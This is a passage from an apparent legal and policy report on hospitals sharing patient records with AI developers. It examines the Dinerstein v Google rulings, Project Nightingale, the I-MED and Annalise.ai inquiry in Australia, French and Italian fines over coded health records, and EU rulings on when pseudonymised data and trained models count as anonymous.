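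Dinerstein also argued that Google was unusually well placed to identify him. He had carried a smartphone with Google apps during both stays, and he alleged that it had sent Google his location. Google could work out which patient he was by matching his movements to the dates and times of treatment in the records, though he did not allege that it had done so.

Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer ruled on the case in September 2020. She thought the transfer itself appeared to satisfy HIPAA's conditions, both for a limited data set and for research with a board's approval. But HIPAA's definition of a sale covers payment in kind, and the licence to use Google's trained models was neither cash nor a fee for preparing the data. She therefore held that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged an unauthorised sale, and therefore a breach of the hospital's promises.

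This part of the ruling has the widest consequences for AI developers, because a hospital that shares a limited data set in return for free use of the finished model may be selling its patients' records, even if it receives no money. But Pallmeyer was deciding only whether the allegation was plausible enough to proceed, and did not find that a sale had taken place.

The contract claim failed anyway, because Illinois law required Dinerstein to show economic loss and seldom compensates people for anxiety in contract cases. He argued that he had overpaid for care that was supposed to include privacy, but he could not say what part of the bill had paid for it. He also asked for a royalty on the use of his records. The district court said that royalties normally compensate people for interference with their property, and he had not shown that he owned the information.

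His other claims failed too. Illinois consumer fraud law also requires a financial loss. To show that Google had wrongly induced the university to break its contract, he had to allege that Google intended the breach, but the university had assured Google that it had the right to disclose the data. Courts in several other states let patients sue over a breach of medical confidentiality, but Illinois courts had not yet recognised such a claim, and Pallmeyer declined to do so before they did.

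### The appeal

Dinerstein lost again in July 2023, for a different reason. In *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled only on standing, the requirement that anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered a real injury or face an imminent one. It found that he had no standing for any of the claims he was still pursuing.

The judges noted that Dinerstein had cited no case in which a court let someone sue over the disclosure of anonymised private information. Dinerstein replied that the records were not properly anonymised. He cited a talk by one of the university's informatics officials that described how ordinary de-identification leaves clues in doctors' notes, such as a patient's age, home and family relations. The judges answered that a weakness in the usual process did not show that the process used for these records had the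 same weakness.

The risk that Google might identify Dinerstein later did not help him either. A plaintiff can win damages only for harm that has already happened, and a court can order a company to prevent future harm only if that harm is "certainly impending". Google had promised not to identify anyone, and Dinerstein had not alleged that it intended to break that promise. The court also held that a broken contract is not an injury in itself, and that under Illinois law medical records belong to the provider.

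The ruling on future risk is understandable given what Dinerstein had alleged, since he had no evidence that Google had tried to identify anyone. But a patient has almost no way to get such evidence. Dinerstein was not a party to the data use agreement, could not inspect Google's systems, and could have demanded documents through his lawyers only if the case had gone forward. The Seventh Circuit also repeatedly called the records "anonymized", although a limited data set is by definition still protected health information.

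As in Prismall's case in London, the patients lost before any court decided whether the transfer was lawful. The appeal judges did not consider whether the licence amounted to a sale. They dismissed the case for lack of federal jurisdiction, so similar claims could in principle go to a state court, where the judges said novel claims under state law belong.

Garmisa reports in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that federal district judges in New York and the District of Columbia have rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach to contract claims, so a patient suing there might at least establish standing. On anonymised data, though, the more recent trend favours companies. In May 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, affirmed the dismissal of a case against Spirit Airlines over software that recorded what visitors did on its website. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *Third Circuit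 Affirms Dismissal Of Session Replay Code Class Action* that collecting anonymised information was not a concrete injury. The case did not involve health records, but a hospital or a developer could cite it.

### Project Nightingale

In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Ascension was giving Google patient records under a programme called Project Nightingale. The records were fully identifiable. Engadget's *Google's patient data project 'Nightingale' is under investigation* (2019) reports that they included names, dates of birth, health histories, laboratory results, diagnoses and hospital stays for tens of millions of people. Ascension had reportedly told neither the patients nor their doctors.

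Ascension was moving its data warehouse to Google's cloud and adopting Google's office software, HIPAA Journal reports. Google was also using Ascension's patient records to design AI software that it hoped would predict the outcomes and risks of procedures and drugs, and read scans.

Ascension did not need its patients' permission because Google was its business associate, HIPAA's term for a contractor that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf. The hospital and contractor must sign an agreement that sets out what the contractor may do with the records, which is generally limited to what the hospital could do itself. The contractor must protect the records, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. The health department can penalise the contractor directly for violations.

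A hospital needs no permission to use records for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of care, developing clinical protocols, managing cases, reviewing staff performance and planning the business. A tool that warns Ascension's doctors about Ascension's patients fits this description fairly easily. But if the main purpose of a quality project is to produce knowledge that applies more generally, HIPAA treats it as research, and the hospital needs authorisation, a waiver or one of the other research routes.

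Under HIPAA, the Royal Free's testing of Streams would probably have counted as health care operations. England's law of confidentiality has no equivalent category, so the Royal Free could not justify the testing on that basis. An American hospital must give patients a general notice of how it uses their information, but the notice need not name its contractors.

The limits are less clear when the contractor also sells software to others. Google could not simply use Ascension's records to develop its own products. However, a business associate may de-identify the records if its agreement with the hospital allows this, and HIPAA then does not restrict how it uses the result. Whether patients' data are used for the contractor's other customers can therefore depend on a single contract clause. HIPAA does not expressly address what happens to a model trained on identifiable records during work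 for one hospital.

Both companies denied wrongdoing. Merrill Foto News' *“Project Nightingale” now facing federal inquiry* quotes their statements of 11 November. Ascension said all the work complied with HIPAA. Google said it could use the data only to provide the services in the agreement, and would not combine the data with its consumer data.

Deven McGraw, a former deputy director at the federal office that enforces HIPAA, thought the arrangement was fairly ordinary. Healthcare IT News' *Judge dismisses data privacy suit against University of Chicago and Google* quotes her as saying that many hospitals have hundreds of business associates with extensive access to patient information. She is probably right about the contract, but it is less certain that patients would have seen it as routine, and HIPAA has no equivalent of the British test of what patients would reasonably expect.

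### An inquiry without a published result

The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the federal health department that enforces HIPAA, opened an inquiry on 12 November 2019. It said it wanted to learn more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records" and make sure the companies had fully implemented HIPAA's protections, according to The Independent's *Project Nightingale*. HIPAA Journal reports that some US senators also questioned Google, found its answers incomplete and turned to Ascension instead.

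The office does not appear to have published any findings, and its detailed questions to the companies are not public. In July 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers filed a freedom of information request for those questions and the companies' replies. The published correspondence, *Project Nightingale investigation documents* (2021), ends with the department marking the request "In Process".

The office can close an inquiry without announcing a result, so its silence does not indicate whether the companies broke the rules. That silence also leaves other hospitals without an official view on how much AI development counts as health care operations. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they depend on this office and state attorneys general to enforce it.

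### The TriNetX data set

Developers can now get records without negotiating with each hospital, and from far more patients than Chicago had. TriNetX, a company that pools records from American health care providers, offers a de-identified data set called Dataworks that covers about 75 million patients. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, August 2026) describes a model that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the drug company Sanofi trained on this data set. They used half of the patients' records for pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general patterns, and kept the other half for later tests.

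The model takes each patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, along with the number of days from the first event to each event. The researchers then adapted it to predict whether patients' asthma would get worse. It did better than the alternatives on all three asthma tasks, though predictions remained difficult. For patients whose asthma was under control at the start, it scored 0.68 on the same scale that Rajkomar and colleagues used.

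Du and colleagues state that their study is exempt from informed consent because it reanalyses existing data, involves no contact with patients and uses de-identified records. The de-identification relies on an expert's determination, last refreshed in December 2020. The researchers could hardly have relied on Safe Harbor, because they selected asthma patients by exact dates and followed them for 365 days.

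The determination was more than five years old when the paper appeared. HIPAA sets no expiry date, although some experts put a time limit on their conclusions because new data and better matching software can raise the risk of re-identification. If Sanofi's copy of the records dates from about 2020, the expert may have assessed it accurately at the time. But the standard depends on what other information is reasonably available to the recipient, which has probably changed since 2020.

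Trained models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of such leakage could undermine a hospital's claim under Safe Harbor that it has no actual knowledge of a way to identify patients, though they consider the law on this point uncertain. Expert Determination has a similar weakness, because the expert judges the risk from an expected recipient of the records, but a company may later release the model to people the expert did not consider.

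Federal regulators have so far paid more attention to security than to consent. In January 2025 the health department proposed stricter security rules for hospitals and their contractors, including mandatory encryption in most cases. In the accompanying explanation, it said that HIPAA protects identifiable patient information in AI training data that these organisations hold. The proposal would not change how developers can obtain records without consent, or apply to data sets that HIPAA counts as de-identified, such as the one Sanofi used.

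## Australian scans used to train Annalise.ai's models

Between April 2020 and January 2022 I-MED, Australia's largest radiology chain, gave patients' scans to Annalise.ai, a company that was training AI to read them, without telling the patients or asking for their consent. On 31 July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided to take no action, because I-MED had removed enough identifying detail that privacy law no longer applied to the records. Kind's office, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published its reasons, so other companies can see what it accepted as de-identification. American regulators are not known to have published a view on either of Google's hospital agreements.

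### How Annalise.ai got the scans

I-MED runs 250 clinics and carries out more than six million procedures a year. Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI* reports that I-MED partnered with Harrison.ai, a Sydney start-up, in 2019, and that the two created Annalise.ai as a joint venture. I-MED therefore part-owned the company that received its patients' records. Harrison.ai has since become the sole owner of Annalise.ai.

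I-MED sent Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds, and a similar number of diagnostic reports. A study is one imaging session, so it may contain several images, and one patient may have several studies. At six million procedures a year, I-MED's clinics would have produced about 11 million studies in those 21 months. If the total was close to 30 million, more than half of the studies predated that period, and a notice in the waiting room would have come too late for many of the patients.

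Annalise.ai's first product, which analyses chest X-rays, was trained on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*, and some of its training data came from sources other than I-MED. The product has been on Australia's register of medical devices since September 2020, so most of the sharing took place after it was ready for sale. The OAIC did not report on whether Annalise.ai needed so many studies. The British regulator had asked that question about the Royal Free's 1.6 million records, but those records included patients' names.

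The news site Crikey revealed the transfer on 19 September 2024. The OAIC made inquiries from the next day until April 2025. Then Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus and the Greens raised concerns. Some lawyers thought the case had exposed a gap in the law. Kind disagreed while her inquiries were still under way. Capital Brief's *Privacy law is ‘clear cut’ on AI, commissioner Carly Kind says* reports that she questioned the term "grey area".

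### When a patient is "reasonably identifiable"

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 gives health information extra protection, but only if it is personal information, meaning it is about someone who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". A clinic that collects personal information for one purpose, in this case diagnosis, may use or disclose it for another only with the patient's consent or under an exception. One exception covers a purpose directly related to the original one, if the patient would reasonably expect the disclosure.

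I-MED did not have patients' consent. It argued that it didn't need to get their consent or notify them, because the records it shared were no longer personal information. Kind therefore had to decide only whether the patients were still reasonably identifiable, not whether they would have expected I-MED to share their scans, the issue that counted against the Royal Free.

The test is objective and practical. The OAIC asks how likely it is that someone could identify a patient from the data in the setting where an organisation holds them, and how much time, money and effort that would take. Even if identification is technically possible, the data usually fall outside the Act when there is "almost no likelihood of it occurring". A scan that counts as de-identified on a company's locked server might therefore be personal information on a public website.

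The OAIC had already applied this test to a harder case in *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), which concerned a government data set with up to 30 years of billing records for each of 2.9 million Australians. Computer scientists had shown that they could decode doctors' ID numbers in the data. They also reported that a few known dates, such as those of an operation or a birth, were enough to pick out many patients. The OAIC accepted the finding about doctors but concluded that the patients were not reasonably identifiable, which the researchers said contradicted their demonstration. I-MED's data set looks well protected by comparison, because I-MED sent its scans to one company under contract, while the government had released its records to the public.

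### What I-MED removed

I-MED first separated the records it planned to share from its main database, which makes it harder for anyone working with the extract to look up the originals. It then processed the records with text recognition software, which can find names in images that an ordinary database search would miss. It also blacked out any text inside a scan or within 10 per cent of its edge, where imaging machines often print the patient's details.

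I-MED used two kinds of hashing on names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that can't easily be turned back into the original. The same input always gives the same string, so two scans of one patient can carry the same string and stay linked.

Hashing is weak when an attacker can guess the inputs. If patient numbers have eight digits, for example, anyone who knows the hash function can hash all 100 million possible numbers and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the OAIC did not report whether I-MED used one. European lawyers would call replacing identifiers with such codes pseudonymisation, and the French and Italian regulators have rejected companies' claims that coded health records were anonymous.

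I-MED also changed each date to a random one within a set number of years. Someone who knew that a neighbour had a chest X-ray on 3 March could therefore not find it by its date. The Chicago records lacked this protection because they included the real treatment dates.

Finally, I-MED grouped unusual values into broad categories. A clinic may have only one patient aged 104, whom someone local could easily recognise, but many patients over 90.

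Within the image itself, these steps change only the text, so they do not prevent the kind of image matching that researchers have shown with retinal scans. In its published reasons, the OAIC does not discuss this risk or explain how I-MED dealt with reports that described a rare illness or an unusual accident in ordinary sentences. OVIC, Victoria's information regulator, has warned that details shared by many people often become unique in combination, which makes records about individuals hard to de-identify.

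### What the contract prohibited

I-MED relied on its contract with Annalise.ai to control the remaining risk. The contract barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make the patients reasonably identifiable, such as combining the scans with named records. It also barred Annalise.ai from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose, because an outsider might have information that would identify the patients. Annalise.ai had to store the data in a secure environment to protect it from theft, and to tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake.

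These terms counted towards de-identification because the test depends on the setting. However, their effect depended on enforcement by I-MED, which had a financial interest in Annalise.ai's success. The OAIC did not report whether anyone had audited Annalise.ai's compliance, or whether the company still had the scans. It also did not consider whether the trained models might retain parts of the scans, although Annalise.ai sells its models to other clinics and the ban on disclosure covered only the data.

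### The identifiers that got through

Kind found the de-identification sufficient for several reasons. I-MED's methods matched many of those that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology endorses, including separate computer systems for the two companies and a data use agreement. I-MED had also written a de-identification policy to guide the sharing. The OAIC's staff looked through samples of the scans and other data and found nothing that identified a patient.

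The process still failed in what the OAIC called "a very small number of instances", in which Annalise.ai received personal information. The OAIC did not give the number, but it said the material was later deleted or de-identified "in both cases", so there may have been only two.

Even a very low error rate matters at this scale. As an illustration, not an estimate of what happened:

1 error per 1,000,000 studies × 30,000,000 studies = 30 studies with identifying details

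Annalise.ai noticed two errors in 30 million studies, a rate of one in 15 million, but there could be many more that it did not notice. Even if the OAIC's staff had checked 1,000 studies chosen at random and found no errors, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to about 90,000 errors in 30 million studies. I-MED and Annalise.ai supplied the samples to the OAIC, which did not publish their size.

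The records that still identified patients were personal information, and I-MED had disclosed them without consent. Kind considered these incidents relatively minor because Annalise.ai had found and reported them itself and the companies had dealt with them. For the rest of the data, she thought I-MED had reduced the overall risk to a sufficiently low level, though not to zero. This is a sensible way to apply a test of likelihood, since no company could guarantee a perfect result across millions of records. But it does little for the patients whose details were disclosed, and the OAIC did not report whether anyone had told them.

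### What the Commissioner left open

Kind closed preliminary inquiries, which are meant to help the Commissioner decide whether to open an investigation. In its announcement, the OAIC stressed that it had not opened one or compelled anyone to produce documents. It ruled out action only "at this time", and Kind can still investigate I-MED over these or other practices. The OAIC also warned against treating the case as an endorsement of I-MED's conduct or an assurance that the company complied with the rest of the Act.

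The same report, however, presents I-MED as a case study of good privacy practice, and companies can reasonably read it as guidance. *De-identified data AI*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, drew "key takeaways" from it for businesses. InnovationAus wrote that the inquiry had cleared I-MED of wrongdoing, which goes further than Kind did.

No other regulator was checking where the scans came from. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices, told the health minister in a November 2024 briefing that device law set no requirements for how developers source or share data. It considered this a matter for privacy law and clinical practice. The briefing appears in the TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). If the Privacy Act does not apply either, patients have to rely on ethics committees and the companies'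 own rules.

### Objections about notice and trust

The academics Stacy Carter and Megan Prictor (2024) criticised the transfer before Kind reached her decision. In *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*, they thought the images were probably sensitive information under the Act and that patients would not reasonably have expected I-MED to share them. Kind's finding went against them on the first point, and she did not need to consider the second.

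Their complaint about notice applies however the law classifies the scans. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", but only about one in five Australians reads and understands such policies. When I-MED set up the venture, it also announced that Annalise.ai would train on millions of anonymised images, though few patients would have seen the press release. Carter and Prictor noted reports that angry patients were avoiding I-MED, which had also suffered a data breach.

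Carter and Prictor did not argue that I-MED should have asked every patient for consent, because too few people answer requests about old records. Australian ethics committees can therefore waive consent when the risks are low, asking is impracticable and there is no likely reason to think patients would have refused. Committees had granted waivers for Annalise.ai's published research. Carter and Prictor also described an alternative called "consent to governance", in which a community helps design the rules for using its data and each person then agrees to any use those rules allow.

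I-MED replied on the day of Kind's decision with *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025), saying it had followed best-practice frameworks from the OAIC and the national science agency, CSIRO. It quoted Kind's praise for its planning but not her warning about endorsement, and it did not explain why it had told patients nothing. According to the consultancy RSM, Harrison.ai had taken the position that consent was I-MED's responsibility.

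InnovationAus reports that I-MED and another chain, PRP Diagnostic Imaging, have since begun asking patients for permission to use their scans to train AI. Asking new patients is evidently feasible, but it does not address consent for millions of older scans.

### Proposals to change the law

The OAIC has kept its position but now puts more emphasis on the position's limits. In *National Health Information Management Conference 2025 keynote*, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Tydd (2025) again offered I-MED as a case study. She also called for robust notice and consent when organisations use health data for secondary purposes, and cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Australians wanted companies to ask before training AI on their data. She said that de-identification is "not a fixed or end state", so organisations must reassess the risk regularly, especially when they receive more data.

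The law had not changed by September 2026, but on 31 August the government released a draft bill, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), for a consultation that closed on 18 September. The government had not introduced the Bill to Parliament and might still amend or abandon it, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* notes.

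Under the draft, a person can be identifiable without a name if the information allows someone to single them out. One example given is "a pseudonym or identifier", which might describe I-MED's hashed codes. But the test would still consider what other information is reasonably available. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, lists cost, effort and controls on re-identification among the factors, so an arrangement like I-MED's could well pass again.

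The new definitions would also apply to data that organisations already hold, so Harrison.ai would have to judge the scans by the new test if it still has them. Organisations that de-identify information they no longer need, instead of destroying it, would have to check regularly that it stays de-identified. It is less clear whether this duty would apply to a company that received the data already de-identified.

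For records that do count as personal, the draft would require any use or disclosure to be "fair and reasonable". A clinic would have to consider what patients expect, how open it has been, whether they have a genuine choice and whether de-identified data would do. It would not always need consent to use records for a new purpose, but it normally would to trade them for money or anything else of value. The consultation paper gives shares as an example, so a clinic that received a stake in a joint venture for identifiable scans would probably have to ask its patients for consent.

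The draft would exempt research from these rules if an ethics committee reviews, approves and monitors it under national standards. A developer might then be able to train on identifiable scans without consent. The Commissioner could limit the exemption to certain kinds of research, and those limits would probably determine how far the exemption covered commercial product development.

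## French and Italian rulings on records called anonymous

Two companies that collected coded records from doctors' computers told European regulators that the records were anonymous, and the regulators disagreed. Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined Thin Srl €15,000 in June 2023. France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000 in September 2024 for processing health data without authorisation. Australia's regulator later accepted a similar argument from I-MED. The French and Italian records were for medical studies and statistics, and neither case concerned AI. But AI developers want the same kind of data, long histories of many patients, and the GDPR requires them to have a lawful basis for using it unless the records are anonymous.

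### Cegedim Santé's panel of doctors

About 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres in France use Cegedim Santé's software. One product, Crossway, manages doctors' appointments, patient files and prescriptions. CNIL's full decision, *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), describes how the company invited some Crossway users, chosen by location, age and specialty, to join what it called an observatory. In return for their patients' data, these doctors got statistical studies, personalised dashboards and a discount on the software. About 2,000 doctors had volunteered, according to Cegedim Santé's response, *Précisions concernant la décision de sanction de la CNIL* (2024). The company had no procedure for asking their patients for consent.

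Crossway regularly extracted data from these doctors' patient files. Until 2022 the extract included:

- year of birth, sex, occupational category, region and the date of each consultation
- allergies, personal and family medical history, height, weight, pulse, blood pressure and diagnoses
- drugs, with the dose and the length of treatment
- sick leave, vaccinations and test results

The extract contained no patient names. Each patient had a code not derived from personal details, and the software encrypted the code again before the file left the doctor's computer. But the code that reached Cegedim Santé was the same every time, so the company could add each new visit to the patient's earlier ones. A patient who saw two doctors on the panel had two codes, which the company could not link.

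Cegedim Santé kept the records for three months and passed them to its clients, some of which were in the same corporate group. By March 2021 the database covered 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes, according to *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

### How three dates single out a patient

Singling someone out means isolating one person's records in a data set, with or without learning the person's name. It is one of three risks that EU regulators described in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation. The others are linkage (connecting records about the same person or group) and inference (deducing a missing detail from those available). If a company's data do not resist all three, the company must show that the risk of re-identification is negligible.

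A rough calculation shows how a persistent code makes it easy to single out a patient. Suppose someone looking for a neighbour's record knows the neighbour's region, year of birth and sex, and the dates of three visits to the doctor last year. The region has 5 million people, half of them women, spread evenly over 80 birth years. Each person sees a doctor on 5 of the year's 250 working days, at random, so each known date fits one person in 50.

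| What the searcher knows | Other people in the region who match |
|---|---|
| Region | 5,000,000 |
| + year of birth | 62,500 |
| + sex | 31,250 |
| + first date | 625 |
| + second date | 12.5 |
| + third date | 0.25 |

With an average of 0.25 other matches, the chance that nobody else in the region fits is about 78 per cent (e^−0.25). There would actually be more matches, because people with chronic illnesses see doctors often and are more likely to fit all three dates by chance. There would be fewer if one of the visits was for an unusual vaccine or a rare drug.

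Without the code, the three visits would be three separate rows, and each could belong to hundreds of people. The code links them to each other and to everything else the doctor recorded about the patient. This is why the CNIL rejected a comparison with OpenDamir, a public file of French health insurance payments that Cegedim Santé cited as an example of anonymous data. Each row in OpenDamir is one reimbursement, and nobody can follow a patient from one row to the next.

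Cegedim Santé also argued that a match might be wrong, because the searcher cannot know whether the neighbour is in the database. This is a good argument if the searcher knows only two dates. The database held 4 million codes in a country of about 68 million people, so it might contain only one matching record even if a dozen people in the region fitted the description, and that record could easily belong to someone other than the neighbour. If the searcher knows three dates, a single matching record most likely belongs to the neighbour.

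### The CNIL's evidence

The CNIL inspected Cegedim Santé in March 2021. Its rapporteur, the official who presents a case to the sanctions committee, later took a small extract of the data and traced the medical care of a 12-year-old child with a long-term illness, using only Excel and the company's list of what its codes meant. The rapporteur did not learn the child's name, but the committee said that under the law a person need only be identifiable, and that location data or other outside sources would make identification much easier. The company also held a table of the doctors' names, which someone could use to find out whom the patient had seen.

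Some of Cegedim Santé's own evidence supported the CNIL. The company submitted an outside assessment that called the data anonymous but calculated the data's k-anonymity, the size of the smallest group of records sharing the same identifying details, as 1. This means at least one patient was unique. In its own analysis, the company combined only year of birth, sex and whether the patient had children, though it held far more data.

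Both assessments covered only data collected after the company's 2022 changes, which included dropping the region and occupation fields. The CNIL did not decide whether these reduced records were anonymous, but it invited the company to ask for its advice.

The committee gave no weight to Cegedim Santé's security measures because, in its view, even excellent security does not affect whether data are personal. The Australian regulator, by contrast, had counted I-MED's contract and Annalise.ai's secure storage towards de-identification.

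### Controller without a permit

The CNIL held that Cegedim Santé was the controller, rejecting its argument that it was only a processor passing data from doctors to its clients. The company chose which doctors could join, set out in their contracts what data it would collect and how often, and limited what its clients could do with the records. It had also described itself as the controller in its privacy impact assessment.

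Under French law, a company that builds a health data warehouse must get the patients' explicit consent, get the CNIL's authorisation or declare that it meets one of the CNIL's published standards. Cegedim Santé had done none of these, although competitors had applied for authorisation. The CNIL punished it for this failure and did not object to the medical studies themselves.

The company had also broken the rules on a government health insurance service that shows doctors what a patient has claimed over the past 12 months. French law lets doctors consult this history, but whenever a panel doctor opened it, Crossway automatically copied it into the patient's file and sent it from there to Cegedim Santé.

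Cegedim Santé attributed the fine to a missed formality and a "disagreement of experts" about anonymity. It complained that the CNIL had inspected the programme in 2001 and 2012 and had accepted its anonymisation process in a 2014 letter. The CNIL answered that in 2014 "anonymity" meant the absence of direct identifiers and that companies have to keep up with changes in the law. Cegedim Santé has some reason to complain, but in the same letter the CNIL recommended ways to secure the data, which suggests it thought data protection law applied.

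The CNIL ordered no changes because the company had stopped handling the records by the end of July 2024. The records now go directly to another company in the group, which is the new controller, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2024).

### The appeal in France

On 13 February 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the fine. It also upheld fines of €800,000 and €200,000 against two related companies, GERS and Santestat, as HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* reports. The group's second database held pharmacy records.

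According to the court's own summary, Conseil d'État (2026), coded data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant because identifying anyone would be unfeasible in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The CNIL's rapporteur had needed little more than a spreadsheet to identify people.

The judges also pointed to the precise dates, and sometimes times, of consultations and purchases. In the pharmacy data, a simple online search was enough to identify the prescribing doctor, according to Inside Privacy's *France’s Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL’s Standard on Anonymization*. The risk was especially high for patients on rare treatments, according to law.co.il's *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026). It did not matter whether the companies had ever tried to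 identify anyone.

### The THIN add-on in Italy

Thin Srl ran the Italian part of The Health Improvement Network (THIN), a database of records from thousands of doctors in six European countries. Cegedim Santé's observatory was also part of THIN, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Sanction de 800 000 euros décidée par la Cnil*.

The Italian case began with a complaint from a family doctor. To take part, doctors had to install an add-on to their software that was supposed to anonymise patients' records and send them to the company. The Garante found that the add-on did not effectively anonymise the records, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

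The add-on replaced each patient's ID with a random code, then hashed that code into a 64-character string. It also reduced dates of birth to the year and sorted heights and weights into broad bands. An independent company then tried to re-identify patients, and THIN discarded any records that seemed at risk. This account comes from *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023) by Trevisan & Cuonzo, an Italian law firm that opposed the decision.

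The Garante ruled that the records were not anonymous, even if the company did not know who the patients were, because hashing kept each patient's information linked to one code.

The Garante fined Thin Srl for breaching the GDPR's articles on lawful processing, health data and informing patients. These duties fall on controllers, so the regulator evidently treated the company as one, even though the records came from the doctors' own software. This fits the CNIL's view that a company can be a controller if it designs the collection for its own purposes.

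Trevisan & Cuonzo objected that the GDPR's test is whether a company can identify a person, not whether it can isolate a record. A company might know that a man in Milan, born in 1993 and weighing between 70 and 80 kilos, had a viral infection on 10 January 2023, and still not know who he is. The firm also criticised the Garante for not considering how much time or money identification would take.

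The Milan example understates the risk because it involves only one visit, while a persistent code links many visits by the same patient. But the criticism of the Garante's reasoning is fair, because the Garante seems to have relied mainly on the existence of the code, whereas the CNIL showed how someone might trace a patient.

Thin Srl appealed, and in December 2023 a Milan court suspended the orders to publicise the decision until an independent expert had examined whether the data were anonymous. It left the fine and the order to comply in force, according to the CNIL. No final judgment is known.

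### *EDPS v SRB*

In September 2025, after both decisions, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on when coded data are personal. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte.

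The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. According to Bird & Bird's *Pseudonimizzazione e dati personali* (2025), a lower court, the General Court, annulled that finding because it did not consider the comments personal data for Deloitte.

The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment but accepted that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient that cannot undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as combining the data with other information. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can identify people, the data count as personal for both the transfer and the new holder's use of them.

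The duty to inform people, however, depends on what the original controller knows when it collects the data. The SRB had the key, so it had to tell the authors about Deloitte even if Deloitte could never identify them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to send coded records to an AI company must tell its patients, even if the records will be anonymous for the company.

### Whether the decisions would survive

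The French decision would probably survive the SRB ruling. The CNIL looked at what Cegedim Santé held and how easily someone could use it to trace a patient, rather than assuming that coded data are always personal. The company had detailed, dated medical histories and the names of the doctors. It said that a separate team within the company kept those names on an isolated computer, but in the SRB case a different organisation held the key.

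The CNIL's case is weakest where it moves from isolating a child's records to identifying the child. It relied on outside data, such as phone locations, without showing that Cegedim Santé was likely to obtain them. The CNIL also dismissed security measures, which is hard to reconcile with *EDPS v SRB* because withholding the key from Deloitte in that case was itself a protective measure. But the Conseil d'État upheld the CNIL's decision five months after that ruling and saw no need to ask the Court of Justice for guidance.

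The CNIL has since rejected a company's argument that *EDPS v SRB* made its coded patient records anonymous. On 26 May 2026 it fined the French arm of IQVIA, a health data company, €5 million. The records came from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors, and the CNIL had authorised both databases that held them. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the records were not anonymous because each patient had a persistent code, the records were detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. The CNIL also noted that IQVIA had never before denied that the data were personal.

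In the IQVIA case, none of the four pharmacies that the CNIL inspected had told customers that their data went to IQVIA, and the pharmacy software sent the data even when customers had refused. If IQVIA had successfully argued that the records were anonymous for it, it would have had no duty of its own to inform those customers or respect their refusal.

The Garante's reasoning, as reported, would probably fail after *EDPS v SRB*, because a regulator cannot treat a code as proof that data are personal for a company without the key. The Garante would have to show how Thin Srl could identify patients from the broad categories left after coding.

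The fine might still stand, because the add-on processed identifiable records before coding them. If Thin Srl was the controller for that step, it needed a lawful basis and had to make sure patients were told, whatever it could do with the records afterwards.

The EDPB has also changed its approach. Its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation treated coded data as personal even if someone else held the key, but its July 2026 draft on anonymisation does not. Its April 2026 draft on scientific research would have done little to help Cegedim Santé, because research projects must still meet national conditions such as France's authorisation rule. In Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), the law professor Douwe Korff warns of continuing attempts to revive a withdrawn Digital Omnibus proposal to change the definition of personal data.

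### When a trained model is anonymous

A model trained on patient records is a file of numbers, and it is not obvious whether those numbers are personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case.

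The EDPB would treat a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself. The other is that a user could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model may count as anonymous on a hospital's private server but not once the developer publishes it. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

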